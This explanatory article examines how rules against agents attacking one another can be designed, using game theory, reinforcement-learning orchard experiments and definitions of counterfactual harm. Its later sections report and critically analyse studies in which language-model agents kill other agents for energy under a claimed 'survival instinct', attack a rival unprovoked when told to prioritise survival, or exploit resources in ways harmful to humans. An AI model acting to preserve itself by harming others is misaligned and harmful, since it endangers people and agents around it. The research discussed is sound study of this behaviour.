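# Non-aggression norms among artificial agents: how rules against harming one another can be introduced, learned and kept

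## Non-aggression norms and the ideas needed to study them

A non-aggression norm is a shared rule that agents do not attack, rob or disable one another. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Research on these norms draws on game theory, simulated societies that computer scientists have run since the 1990s, and newer experiments with learning programs and language models.

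Suppose two delivery robots, each with its own program, reach the last free charging point with their batteries nearly flat. They could take turns, and both would finish the day a little late. But one has an arm that can reach the other's power switch. If it uses the arm, it can charge alone and finish on time, leaving the other switched off in the corridor. This would be aggression, which is an action that takes from, damages or disables another agent to the attacker's expected advantage. Bumping another robot by accident may also damage it, but this is not aggression because it has no expected advantage.

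### What makes a rule a norm

The literature defines norms in many ways. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, reduced these definitions to a behavioural rule that the majority of a population considers valid, with the size of that majority depending on the problem. This section uses a slightly fuller definition: a norm is a rule of behaviour that most members of a group follow and expect others to follow, usually backed by sanctions. A sanction is a penalty that other agents impose on one who breaks the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that some norms carry no sanctions, and that people often conform even when nobody could catch them.

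The part about expectation comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In her account, a person prefers to follow a norm if she believes that enough others follow it and that enough others think she ought to. A robot can fit this description without a rich inner life if it stores an estimate of how other robots behave and how they respond to a robot that reaches for switches.

Peace at the charging point can have other causes. If the building's owner puts a steel cage round every bay, attacks stop because the robots can't reach one another. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, call a rule enforced in this way a "regimented" norm. Their example is a school that forbids parking at its door and then puts a barrier round the space. Hollander and Wu, however, hold that an agent must be able to violate a norm, so by their definition the caged robots follow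 none. This stricter usage is more helpful because it separates cages, which fail when an agent finds a gap, from norms, which fail when too many agents stop keeping them.

A robot might also wait its turn out of habit. The encyclopedia's example of a mere habit is brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does, but not because others do. One can test whether the robot is following a norm or a habit by changing how others behave, since a habit will persist while obedience to a norm will weaken.

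Conventions are closer to norms. Mellema and colleagues adopt the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention: everyone conforms, expects the rest to conform, and prefers to conform provided the rest do. Robots that all pass each other on the right follow a convention in this sense. A robot that passes on the left collides with someone, so the convention needs no enforcement. A ban on attacking has no such built-in penalty, and the more peaceful the other robots are, the easier they are to rob. The distinction is not sharp, though. Mellema and colleagues describe pedestrians who keep to the right even on an empty street in the middle of the night, and for these pedestrians the convention has become a norm. Some researchers use the two words interchangeably, as in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026). When a paper reports that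 a norm has appeared, it is worth checking whether the agents in the experiment ever had anything to gain by breaking it.

Finally, a non-aggression norm does not require agents to help one another. A third robot that rolls past the dead one in the corridor has not broken the norm, and neither has a robot that never moves. A society can therefore follow the norm fully while its members let one another's batteries run flat. Prohibitions are also easier to build than duties. Saam and Harrer (1999), in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, summarise an argument by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi that rules built in as limits on an agent's possible actions can express "don't" but not "do".

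### Payoffs and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory describes the charging point using payoffs, numbers that measure how well each outcome serves each agent. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff for the agent choosing the row and the second is the payoff for the other agent.

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

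If the other agent holds back, attacking earns 5 and holding back earns 3. If the other attacks, attacking earns 1 and holding back earns 0. Attacking is better either way, so two agents who reason correctly get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where holding back is usually called "cooperating" and attacking is called "defecting".

Mutual attack is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Mutual peace is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by attacking.

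Other contests have different payoffs. In the Hawk-Dove game, two fighters risk an injury that outweighs the value of the prize, and the best reply to an attacker is to yield. Norms are worth discussing in both games because the agents' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call such situations "mixed-motive" and argue that they are common, while situations of pure conflict, where any gain to one side is a loss to the other, are rare and occur almost only in two-player games.

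### How attacking spreads

Evolutionary game theory is the study of which strategies become more common when successful ones are copied more often. It does not assume that agents reason. In a large population where 90 per cent of agents hold back, 10 per cent attack and all meet at random, holding back earns on average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, while attacking earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population average is 2.89. If each strategy's share in the next round is its present share multiplied by its own payoff and divided by the population average, the peaceful share falls to 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84 per cent. It falls to 75, 63 and 48 per cent over the next three rounds, and after eight rounds in total fewer than 1 agent in 100 holds back. The average payoff is by then close to 1.

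This is a step-by-step version of what is called the replicator dynamics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that imitation, as well as reproduction, can produce these dynamics. This happens if each agent compares its latest payoff with that of a randomly chosen other agent and, when the other did better, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

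A strategy that can hold its ground against newcomers is evolutionarily stable. Write π(x | y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. Then σ is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy μ, one of these holds:

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that σ does better against the established population than the newcomer does; or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that the two tie against the established population but σ does better against the newcomer.

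With the payoffs in the table, attacking passes the test because an attacker earns 1 against other attackers, while a peaceful newcomer earns 0. Holding back fails because a single attacker among peaceful agents earns 5, while they earn 3.

A simulated population that starts with no attackers will stay peaceful forever under the replicator dynamics, because reproduction and imitation only copy strategies that some agent already plays. Its peacefulness is therefore not evidence that the norm is stable. Researchers can check stability with an invasion test, in which they add a few agents that break the norm and see whether those agents do better and spread.

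Random meeting is a strong assumption too. In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed agents on a grid where each played only its neighbours. When a defector earned 2.8 from a cooperator and two cooperators earned 1.1 each, defection filled the grid within six generations in the run that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. When the defector's gain was cut to 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted in a repeating cycle. Defecting was still the better choice in any single encounter, but cooperators survived because they formed clusters and mostly met each other.

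### Agents that learn and agents that read

Many artificial agents change their behaviour during their lifetime by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, such as a rival one metre away and a battery at 4 per cent. It picks an action, such as waiting, plugging in or reaching for the switch. It then receives a reward, a number that the designer has tied to results, for instance one point per minute of charging. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, often with some randomness. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time.

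In the simplest version, the agent keeps an estimate of what each action earns and corrects it a little after every try:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

If both estimates start at 0 and the partner is peaceful, one attack, with reward 5, raises the estimate for attacking to 0.5, and one peaceful turn, with reward 3, raises the estimate for holding back to 0.3. The agent gradually comes to favour attacking, although aggression appears nowhere in its code. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at once. The results are harder to predict because what each agent has learned goes out of date as the others learn. For example, once the partner also attacks, attacking earns 1 instead of 5.

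In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions. A surrounding program describes the situation in words, the model responds with an action, and the program carries it out and describes the result. Such an agent can play a game it was never trained on, because its behavior comes from earlier training on text and from any instructions in the description. A designer can therefore introduce a non-aggression norm by adding a sentence to the description. Only an experiment can show whether the agent then follows that sentence, the payoffs, or neither.

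### Good for the group, good for each agent, and within reach

Arguments about peace among agents often run together three questions which have different answers.

One question is whether peace would benefit the group. In the table it would, because two agents earn 6 in total when neither attacks, 5 when one does and 2 when both do. Dafoe and colleagues call this the planner's perspective, meaning the view of someone who looks after the welfare of a whole population.

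Another question is whether holding back benefits individual agents, given what the others do. Dafoe and colleagues call this the individual perspective, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma holding back does not benefit them. A norm can change this. Suppose that peaceful agents, when attacked, impose a sanction of 3 on the attacker, and assume for now that doing so does not lower their own payoffs. Attacking a peaceful agent now earns 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back. Attackers do not punish each other, so among attackers an attack still earns 1 and holding back still earns 0. The game now has two equilibria, one where all agents are peaceful and one where all attack. In Bicchieri's account, which does not rely on punishment alone, a norm combined with the right expectations also changes people's preferences and turns a dilemma into a coordination problem.

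Whether the agents can reach peace depends on where they start. If a share p of the population holds back, a peaceful agent earns 3p on average and an attacker earns 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so holding back earns more only when p is above one half. Under the same imitation rule and the same sanction, a population that starts 60 per cent peaceful moves to peace, while one that starts 40 per cent peaceful moves to general attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that describing norms as equilibria does not show how a group arrives at one. It also gives an example of a norm collapsing, in which a large band of thieves moves into an honest community and people stop expecting honesty of each other.

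### Imposing a rule and letting one emerge

Hollander and Wu distinguish norms that an authority creates and enforces from norms that emerge through repeated interactions between agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergence in general as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and cannot be deduced from the parts taken singly. Researchers who study emergent norms usually say that a norm has emerged once a large enough fraction of agents behave in the same way. This is a weak standard for non-aggression. If chargers are plentiful, every robot may leave its neighbours alone even if no rule forbids aggression. Saam and Harrer note that a purely statistical notion of norms cannot distinguish obeying a rule from merely behaving regularly or from avoiding punishment.

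A designer can choose a good rule but may not control every agent that joins. Norms that emerge among the agents themselves can accommodate newcomers, but they are not guaranteed to be peaceful. Experiments with people have also found that punishment by peers can keep an inefficient norm in place.

Most practical proposals therefore combine the two. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) presents a framework, Nest, that accepts norms imposed from above and also lets agents develop norms through sanctions, direct messages and hints. In its simulations, norms emerged faster with messages and hints added than with sanctions alone. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems, 2025) describes a wider shift from observing how norms form to engineering the process. One of its examples is a system in which language models generate norms to reduce conflict in an artificial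 town. Even a rule from an authority has to spread, and Hollander and Wu call it only a "potential norm" until enough of the population has adopted it. In simulations where a norm supposedly emerges unaided, the designers still chose the rewards, decided who can observe whom, and gave the agents a way to punish.

The designer of a non-aggression norm has to start with the payoffs, because a rule against attacks that never pay off is unnecessary, and a rule against very profitable ones needs strong support. The designer must then specify which acts the rule forbids, which agents it covers, and what counts as an agent's own. For example, the finder-keeper norm protects an agent while it eats food assigned to it as the finder. Next, the designer can build the rule into the agents. Some agents will break it or arrive without it, so someone must punish them and accept a lower payoff for doing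 so, and newcomers must be able to learn the rule from the punishments they see. Where no one enforces a rule, self-interested agents may still hold back because they fear retaliation or a bad reputation, or they may explicitly agree not to attack. Finally, the designer must test the result against agents that break the rule, in small games and in simulated towns of language-model agents.

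## Working out when attacking pays

When a game is defined by a payoff table, the table shows whether an agent gains by attacking. In a simulated world where agents learn by trial and error, researchers have to estimate that table by watching the agents play. Payoffs only partly explain whether agents run by language models attack, because these agents also respond to the wording of their instructions.

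### The Hawk-Dove game

Two agents want the same prize, worth V. A Hawk attacks, and keeps fighting until it wins or suffers an injury that costs C. A Dove never attacks, and gives up the prize if the other agent does. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, so each earns (V − C)/2 on average. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, which leaves unhurt with nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each. With V = 4 and C = 10, the agent choosing the row earns:

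| | Other attacks | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −3 | 4 |
| **Yield** | 0 | 2 |

Attacking is better against an agent that yields, and yielding is better against an agent that attacks. What pays therefore depends on how common attackers are. If a share p of the population attacks and agents meet at random, the average payoffs are:

- attacking: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p
- yielding: 0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

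Attackers and yielders earn the same when 4 − 7p = 2 − 2p, which gives p = 0.4. If only 30 per cent attack, attackers earn 1.9 and yielders 1.4, so attacking spreads. If 50 per cent attack, attackers earn 0.5 and yielders 1, so attacking declines. The share of attackers therefore returns to 40 per cent from either side. The same steps with V and C in place of the numbers give p = V/C whenever V is smaller than C.

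At this point every agent averages 1.2, compared with 2 if nobody attacked. The 0.8 difference comes only from fights between attackers, which make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of meetings. Each fight lowers the pair's combined payoff by 10, or 5 per agent. Attacking a Dove doesn't change the group's total, because the attacker gains what the Dove loses. Attackers do no better than Doves, but the group can't return to peace on its own, because a lone attacker among Doves earns 4 every time.

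Maynard Smith and Price (1973) introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with animals taking turns to threaten, strike or retreat. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, and each dangerous blow had a 10 per cent chance of causing one. Hawks lost an average of 19.5 points against other Hawks. A strategy called Mouse, which ran away from the first dangerous blow, gained an average of 19.5 against Hawks because it saved time and energy. Hawks therefore could not take over the population.

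The two-by-two table and the V/C result come from *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, by Maynard Smith and Parker (1976). They pointed out that at equilibrium, either a fixed share of the population always attacks or every individual attacks some of the time. The average rate of attack is the same in both cases, but a designer can single out habitual attackers only in the first. They also showed that a visible difference between the contestants, such as which of them found the prize, can settle the contest without a fight.

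### When the prize is worth more than the injury

If V is greater than C, V/C is greater than 1, and everyone attacks. With V = 4 and C = 2, two attackers earn 1 each, while an agent that yields to an attacker still earns 0. Attacking is now better whatever the other agent does, and the game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Keeping the prize at 4 and changing only the cost of injury gives:

| Cost of injury | Share that attacks | Average payoff |
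|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 2 |

Making fights safer can therefore leave everyone worse off. If a designer fits robots with soft bumpers that cut the injury cost from 10 to 5, the number of attackers doubles and the average payoff falls by two thirds. Below a cost of 4, every agent attacks, so further padding adds no attackers and raises the average payoff. Making fights more dangerous reduces attacks but never eliminates them, because the share of attackers, V/C, stays above zero however large C is.

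Whether attacking pays also depends on how likely the attacker is to be hurt. In the Hawk-Dove game, an attacker that meets another attacker has an even chance of injury. Maynard Smith and Price noted that if a single blow caused serious injury 90 per cent of the time instead of 10, Hawk would become stable, because whoever struck first would usually win. A robot that can reach a rival's power switch has a weapon of this kind, because it can do severe damage with almost no harm to itself.

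### Estimating the payoffs from play

In a simulated world, attacking usually takes several moves. An agent has to learn to find its rival, turn, aim and perhaps give chase. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) developed a way to obtain a payoff table for such a world. A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which behaviour that benefits each agent individually leaves the group worse off.

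In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple earns a reward of 1, and another appears in the same spot after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits carry no reward or penalty, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps in many versions of this game, varying how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit agent stayed out. They then counted how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired often when apples were scarce and hit agents stayed out for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful and hit agents returned quickly. Where the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

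Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one apple appears every 10 steps and two agents share the apples equally, so each gets 0.05 apples per step. An agent on its own gets 0.1. Removing the rival for 25 steps then gains the attacker an extra 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 apples. If the attacker spends 10 steps chasing the rival and picks nothing during that time, it loses 0.5 apples, so it still comes out ahead. If the rival is back after 5 steps, the attacker gains only 0.25 apples, which is less than it lost in the chase. If apples appear faster than both agents together can pick them, the attacker gains nothing by removing the rival.

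To build the payoff table, Leibo and colleagues sorted the trained policies into two groups. Policies from versions with plentiful apples and short exclusion counted as peaceful, and policies from versions with scarce apples and long exclusion counted as aggressive. The researchers then drew pairs of policies, let each pair play an episode, and averaged the rewards for each combination until the figures settled. This gives four numbers: R for each of two peaceful agents, P for each of two aggressive ones, T for an aggressive agent facing a peaceful one, and S for the peaceful agent in that match. The game is a social dilemma if:

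- R > P and R > S, so that mutual peace beats both mutual attack and being the victim;
- 2R > T + S, so that two peaceful agents earn more in total than an attacker and its victim; and
- T > R, which the researchers call greed, or P > S, which they call fear, or both.

The Hawk-Dove game with V = 4 and C = 10 has greed, because T (4) is higher than R (2), but no fear, because yielding to an attacker earns 0 and fighting back earns −3. The second condition is a tie in this game, since robbery only moves the prize from one agent to the other. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering had both greed and fear, which makes them Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents tended to take turns knocking each other out, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time. Yielding therefore earned less than fighting back, and nothing in the payoffs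 would stop attacks from spreading to everyone.

This method compares only the policies that the researchers sampled. A peaceful policy that trained among plentiful apples has had little practice at dodging a beam, and a peaceful agent with more practice might do better against attackers. The same experiments provide some evidence for this, because agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to experience improving dodging more than aiming.

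### Driving rivals out of a shared orchard

In Gathering the apples always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied an orchard where apples can stop growing back. An empty spot has a 10 per cent chance per step of growing an apple if more than four apples remain nearby, a 1 per cent chance if there are only one or two, and no chance if there are none. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

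For about 900 episodes the agents wandered around picking the apples they came across, and learned not to fire because it brought them nothing. Then they became good at picking and stripped the orchard bare. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500 they began to discover that, when few apples were left, hitting a rival saved those apples for the attacker. Gradually they came to fire when apples were more plentiful too.

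The harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level, although the agents were fighting more than ever. With some pickers always out of the game, the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to find out whether firing benefited the individual agent. The diagram extends the payoff table to many agents by plotting the average reward from each of two choices against the number of agents making one of them. After 3,000 episodes of training, agents that used the beam received more reward than agents that did not, however many others refrained, so the equilibrium was for every agent to fire. But the group's average reward was highest when seven agents refrained and the rest fired.

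A non-aggression norm that banned firing in this orchard would remove the only limit on the harvest, and all the agents might end up with fewer apples. A designer would need a second rule about how many apples to leave on the trees.

Attacking also changed how rewards were distributed. When only one of twelve agents could fire, it stayed in a small part of the map, drove the others away and harvested its territory sustainably. The others generally exhausted the rest of the orchard and earned less. When all the agents could fire and walls made some areas easy to defend, rewards became more unequal. On one map where the areas also differed in quality, the first agent to learn how to keep others out stayed ahead for the rest of training.

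Researchers still use both games. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of faster versions for training agents, includes Schelling diagrams for three orchards. In these diagrams, agents do better by overharvesting once some of the others do, which is fear in the sense defined above. This happens because overharvesters take the last apple in a patch and nothing grows there again. *Gossip Agents* (2026) repeats the 2017 explanation that the orchard survives through exclusion rather than restraint.

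Language models have not solved the harvesting problem either. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five copies of the same model in orchards whose regrowth rules the agents had to discover. Each team played five trials in the same orchard and could carry notes from one trial to the next. All eight models tested eventually ran out of apples, including the two best, GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Exhausting an orchard, though not itself aggression, creates the kind of scarcity in which the 2017 agents learned that firing was worthwhile.

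In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models each wrote a program for playing Gathering. Ten copies of the program played together, and the model then revised it three times in light of the results. A model given only the average reward wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves. Adding measures of equality, sustainability and peace led to programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. The group collected barely more apples, though. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, its reward per step was 4.59 with the extra measures and 4.58 without them.

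Gallego's peaceful programs are good evidence that dividing the territory works for the group, but they don't show whether an individual would gain by attacking. Every agent ran the same code, and the model was optimizing their average, which doesn't rise when one copy robs another. An agent has an incentive to attack only when it can run different code from the rest, and Gallego left mixed groups to future work.

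### Language-model agents with nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language-model agents the option of killing each other for energy. The agents' world is modelled on Sugarscape, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for resources on a grid. An agent spends 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also reproduce, send messages and give energy to others nearby. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no goal in the instructions. They told the agents that they could "attack and kill" others within view to get their energy, and mentioned no cost or risk of doing so.

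In longer runs with up to 60 agents and energy sources on the grid, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents concentrated on reproducing and did not attack. To create extreme scarcity, the researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. They repeated this test with a sentence added to the instructions telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

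| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, with "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked, although on the payoffs alone every agent should have. A successful attack brought up to 20 units, enough for about 20 more steps of standing still, and the instructions gave no reason to expect an injury. A payoff table predicts a trained agent's behaviour fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how these models behave, so a designer would have to test each one separately.

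The figures are shaky. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would still turn up about 8 per cent of the time. The experiment is also weak evidence about how scarcity itself affects attacks, because the two-agent trials differed from the longer runs in the number of agents and their history as well as in energy supply. The table fits poorly with Masumori and Ikegami's claim that aggression appears only in larger models, since GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked.

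The paper calls this behaviour a "survival instinct". Its experiments do establish that some models will kill another agent for energy when the instructions offer the option and nobody has told them to survive. Milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", gave similar results. The paper's explanation, that models learn survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, is plausible.

The word "instinct" suggests a stable drive that operates across situations, and the evidence for one is weak. The argument for it is that GPT-4o attacked less when it was told about a game, so its earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine instinct. But the same drop would occur if the model were continuing whatever kind of story its instructions suggested, and instructions about dying agents who can kill for energy suggest a grim one.

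Another of their experiments counts against the idea that a single drive makes models both willing to kill and reluctant to die. They told agents to fetch a treasure and warned them that the path crossed deadly poison. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which attacked in half of the scarcity trials, went into the poison every time. Claude-3.5-Haiku, which never attacked and usually gave its energy away, complied in only a third of the trials. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the models formed real goals or reproduced patterns from text.

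Instructions can also lead an agent to attack others it has no other reason to fight. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulated agent whose instructions emphasised its own survival and reproduction. When resources were scarce, it decided that another agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it without provocation. The victim never hit back, but a coalition of other agents later killed the attacker. This is a single case, but it shows that an attack which looks worthwhile against one rival may not be worthwhile in a larger group.

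### A checklist for the designer

The models and experiments suggest five things to check before writing a rule.

- Is the resource scarce? Scarcity makes a rival's share worth taking, and in Gathering agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back fast enough. Plenty is no guarantee with language models, however. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), some models exploited resources in ways that harmed humans up to 36 times per simulation, even when resources were abundant.
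- Is attacking cheap? The cost includes time and skill as well as the risk of injury. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks fired more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. A weapon that is too difficult for today's agents may be cheap for their successors.
- How long does an attack remove a rival? A short exclusion may not repay the chase, while a permanent one gives the attacker the victim's share for good. Designers can often change this directly, for example by letting a robot restart itself after another robot has switched it off.
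- Can other agents tell who attacked? In the orchard experiments every rival appeared in the same colour, so a victim could not single out a repeat offender by its appearance. Nobody varied this, and recognition could work in either direction. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, extended the Hawk-Dove game to bystanders who watch a fight and then change how they treat the fighters. If bystanders avoid or punish a known attacker, attacking pays less, but if they give way to a known winner, it pays more.
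- How much does the future matter? Agents that will not meet again have no retaliation to fear. Maynard Smith and Price also found that all-out fighting becomes the best strategy when retreating costs as much as an injury, as it would for an animal that gets only one chance to mate. But patience does not by itself make agents peaceful. In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes only after the effort of hitting it.

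## Writing the rule: what is protected and who is covered

Once a designer knows that attacks benefit the attacker, the next step is to word a rule against them. "Do not attack" is too vague for a program to follow, but a more specific rule can miss other ways of causing the same harm. If the delivery robots may not touch each other's power switches, one robot can still disable another by pulling out its plug, or by blocking the charging bay until the other robot's battery runs down.

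### What the rule protects

The narrowest rule protects only the agents themselves, so no agent may damage or disable another. A wider rule also protects possessions, which requires the designer to define what belongs to whom. The widest rule also protects access to resources, so an agent that drives others out of an orchard commits aggression even if it never hits anyone.

Wider rules are harder to check. An observer can see one agent's beam hit another, but to recognise a theft it also needs to know who owned the food, and to recognise a denial of access it has to estimate what the victim would otherwise have eaten. Wider rules also apply to ordinary behaviour, since every agent that eats an apple leaves one fewer for the rest.

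The designer must also choose whether to ban only direct attacks or foreseeable harm as well. If only direct attacks are banned, agents in a shared orchard can still starve one another by picking too much fruit. A ban on foreseeable harm might forbid this, but the designer would then need to define harm.

### Harm compared with what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to the victim with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, which serves as the baseline:

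harm = max(0, victim's payoff under the default action − victim's actual payoff)

If the default action could have had several outcomes, the harm is the average of this quantity over those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Benefit is calculated the same way, with the two payoffs swapped.

Suppose that agents A and B reach the last food item together. It is worth 4. A eats it and B gets nothing. The harm to B depends on the default action for A:

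| Default action for A | What B would have had | Harm to B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the food to B | 4 | 4 |
| Share it equally | 2 | 2 |
| Eat any food it reaches | 0 | 0 |
| Fight B for it | 4 or −10, with equal chances | 2 |

The last row shows a Hawk-Dove fight between two attackers. By avoiding it, A causes B an average harm of 2 and an average benefit of 5, a net gain of 3 for B. A designer who uses the normal conduct of a violent society as the baseline can therefore make almost any theft appear to benefit its victim.

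Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and they regard the freedom to choose it as an advantage. In one of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, the default is to keep them, so she does him no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him. Likewise, the formula can't determine whether A's meal was aggression until the designer decides whether B was entitled to the food.

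A second difficulty arises when someone else would have done the same damage. Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues deal with this by separating total harm, which includes every effect of the act, from direct harm, which leaves out its effect on what other people do. Alice's direct harm is the full value of the clubs.

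A non-aggression norm needs to specify whether it measures the direct harm of an attack or the total harm, which takes into account what the victim would probably have lost anyway. Suppose A robs B of food worth 4 in a population where 40 per cent of agents attack, and one other agent would have passed by before B finished eating. B would have kept the food 60 per cent of the time, so the total harm is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If everyone else attacks, the total harm falls to zero. A rule based on total harm would therefore excuse robbery most readily where robbery is most common. The direct harm is 4 regardless of how many other agents attack.

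Judging acts by direct harm can also give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues describe a captive whom Eve is about to torture to death. Alice is too far away to free him, so she shoots him to give him a painless death. Her shot does direct harm but no total harm, and most people would judge her by the total. Yet the case has the same causal structure as one in which a thief steals one dollar and prevents another thief from stealing two. A designer could ban acts by their direct harm but make an exception for agents that act to spare the victim something worse. The exception would need to be very narrow, because an agent's purpose is hard to verify.

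In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when another act could have left them better off. Suppose A eats all the food. A harms B if B's default level is a fair share, but if the level is bare survival, A harms B only if B starves. Beckers and colleagues allow for disagreement about the level, and they interpret disputes over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life as disagreements about which level to use.

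This approach suits a rule that guarantees every agent a minimum, but Richens and colleagues give a reason why it suits a non-aggression norm less well. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs and Eve robs Bob, which Eve would not have dared to do if he had been holding one. The robbery counts as harm only if the level is set above where it leaves Bob. But then Alice has harmed Bob too, because she could have prevented the robbery by giving him a club. This treats a bystander as an aggressor, although a non-aggression norm imposes no duty to help. A designer who uses a default action instead can avoid this by specifying that Alice's default is to keep what is hers.

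A rule against foreseeable harm requires agents to make these comparisons before they act, by averaging over what might happen. Counting outcomes is not enough, because two actions with the same outcomes can differ in the harm they do. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but the first harms no one, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without it. Similarly, an observer who counts starved agents cannot tell which of them would have starved anyway. To follow a rule against foreseeable harm, an agent needs a model of what causes what, which it would not need to follow a ban on direct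 attacks. Two agents with different models may disagree about whether either has broken the rule.

### The finder-keeper experiment

In 1995, Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi published a simulation of a rule that protects possessions. *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* (Staller and Petta, 2001) describes it in detail. Fifty agents lived on a grid of 10 by 10 cells whose opposite edges were connected. The grid held 25 food items, each worth 20 units of strength, and every agent started with 40. Eating an item took two turns, after which a new one appeared in a random cell.

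An agent lost 1 unit when it moved one cell and none when it stayed put. An agent standing on food ate it. Otherwise it went to any free food that it could see in the four adjacent cells or smell two steps away. It considered attacking an agent that was eating next to it only if it found no free food. The attacker and the eater each lost 4 units in an attack. The stronger agent got the food, and if they were equally strong, the eater kept it.

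The experiment had three conditions, and in each one all 50 agents followed the same strategy:

- **Blind:** attack any eater within reach.
- **Strategic:** attack an eater only if it is no stronger than you.
- **Normative:** attack an eater unless it is eating its own food.

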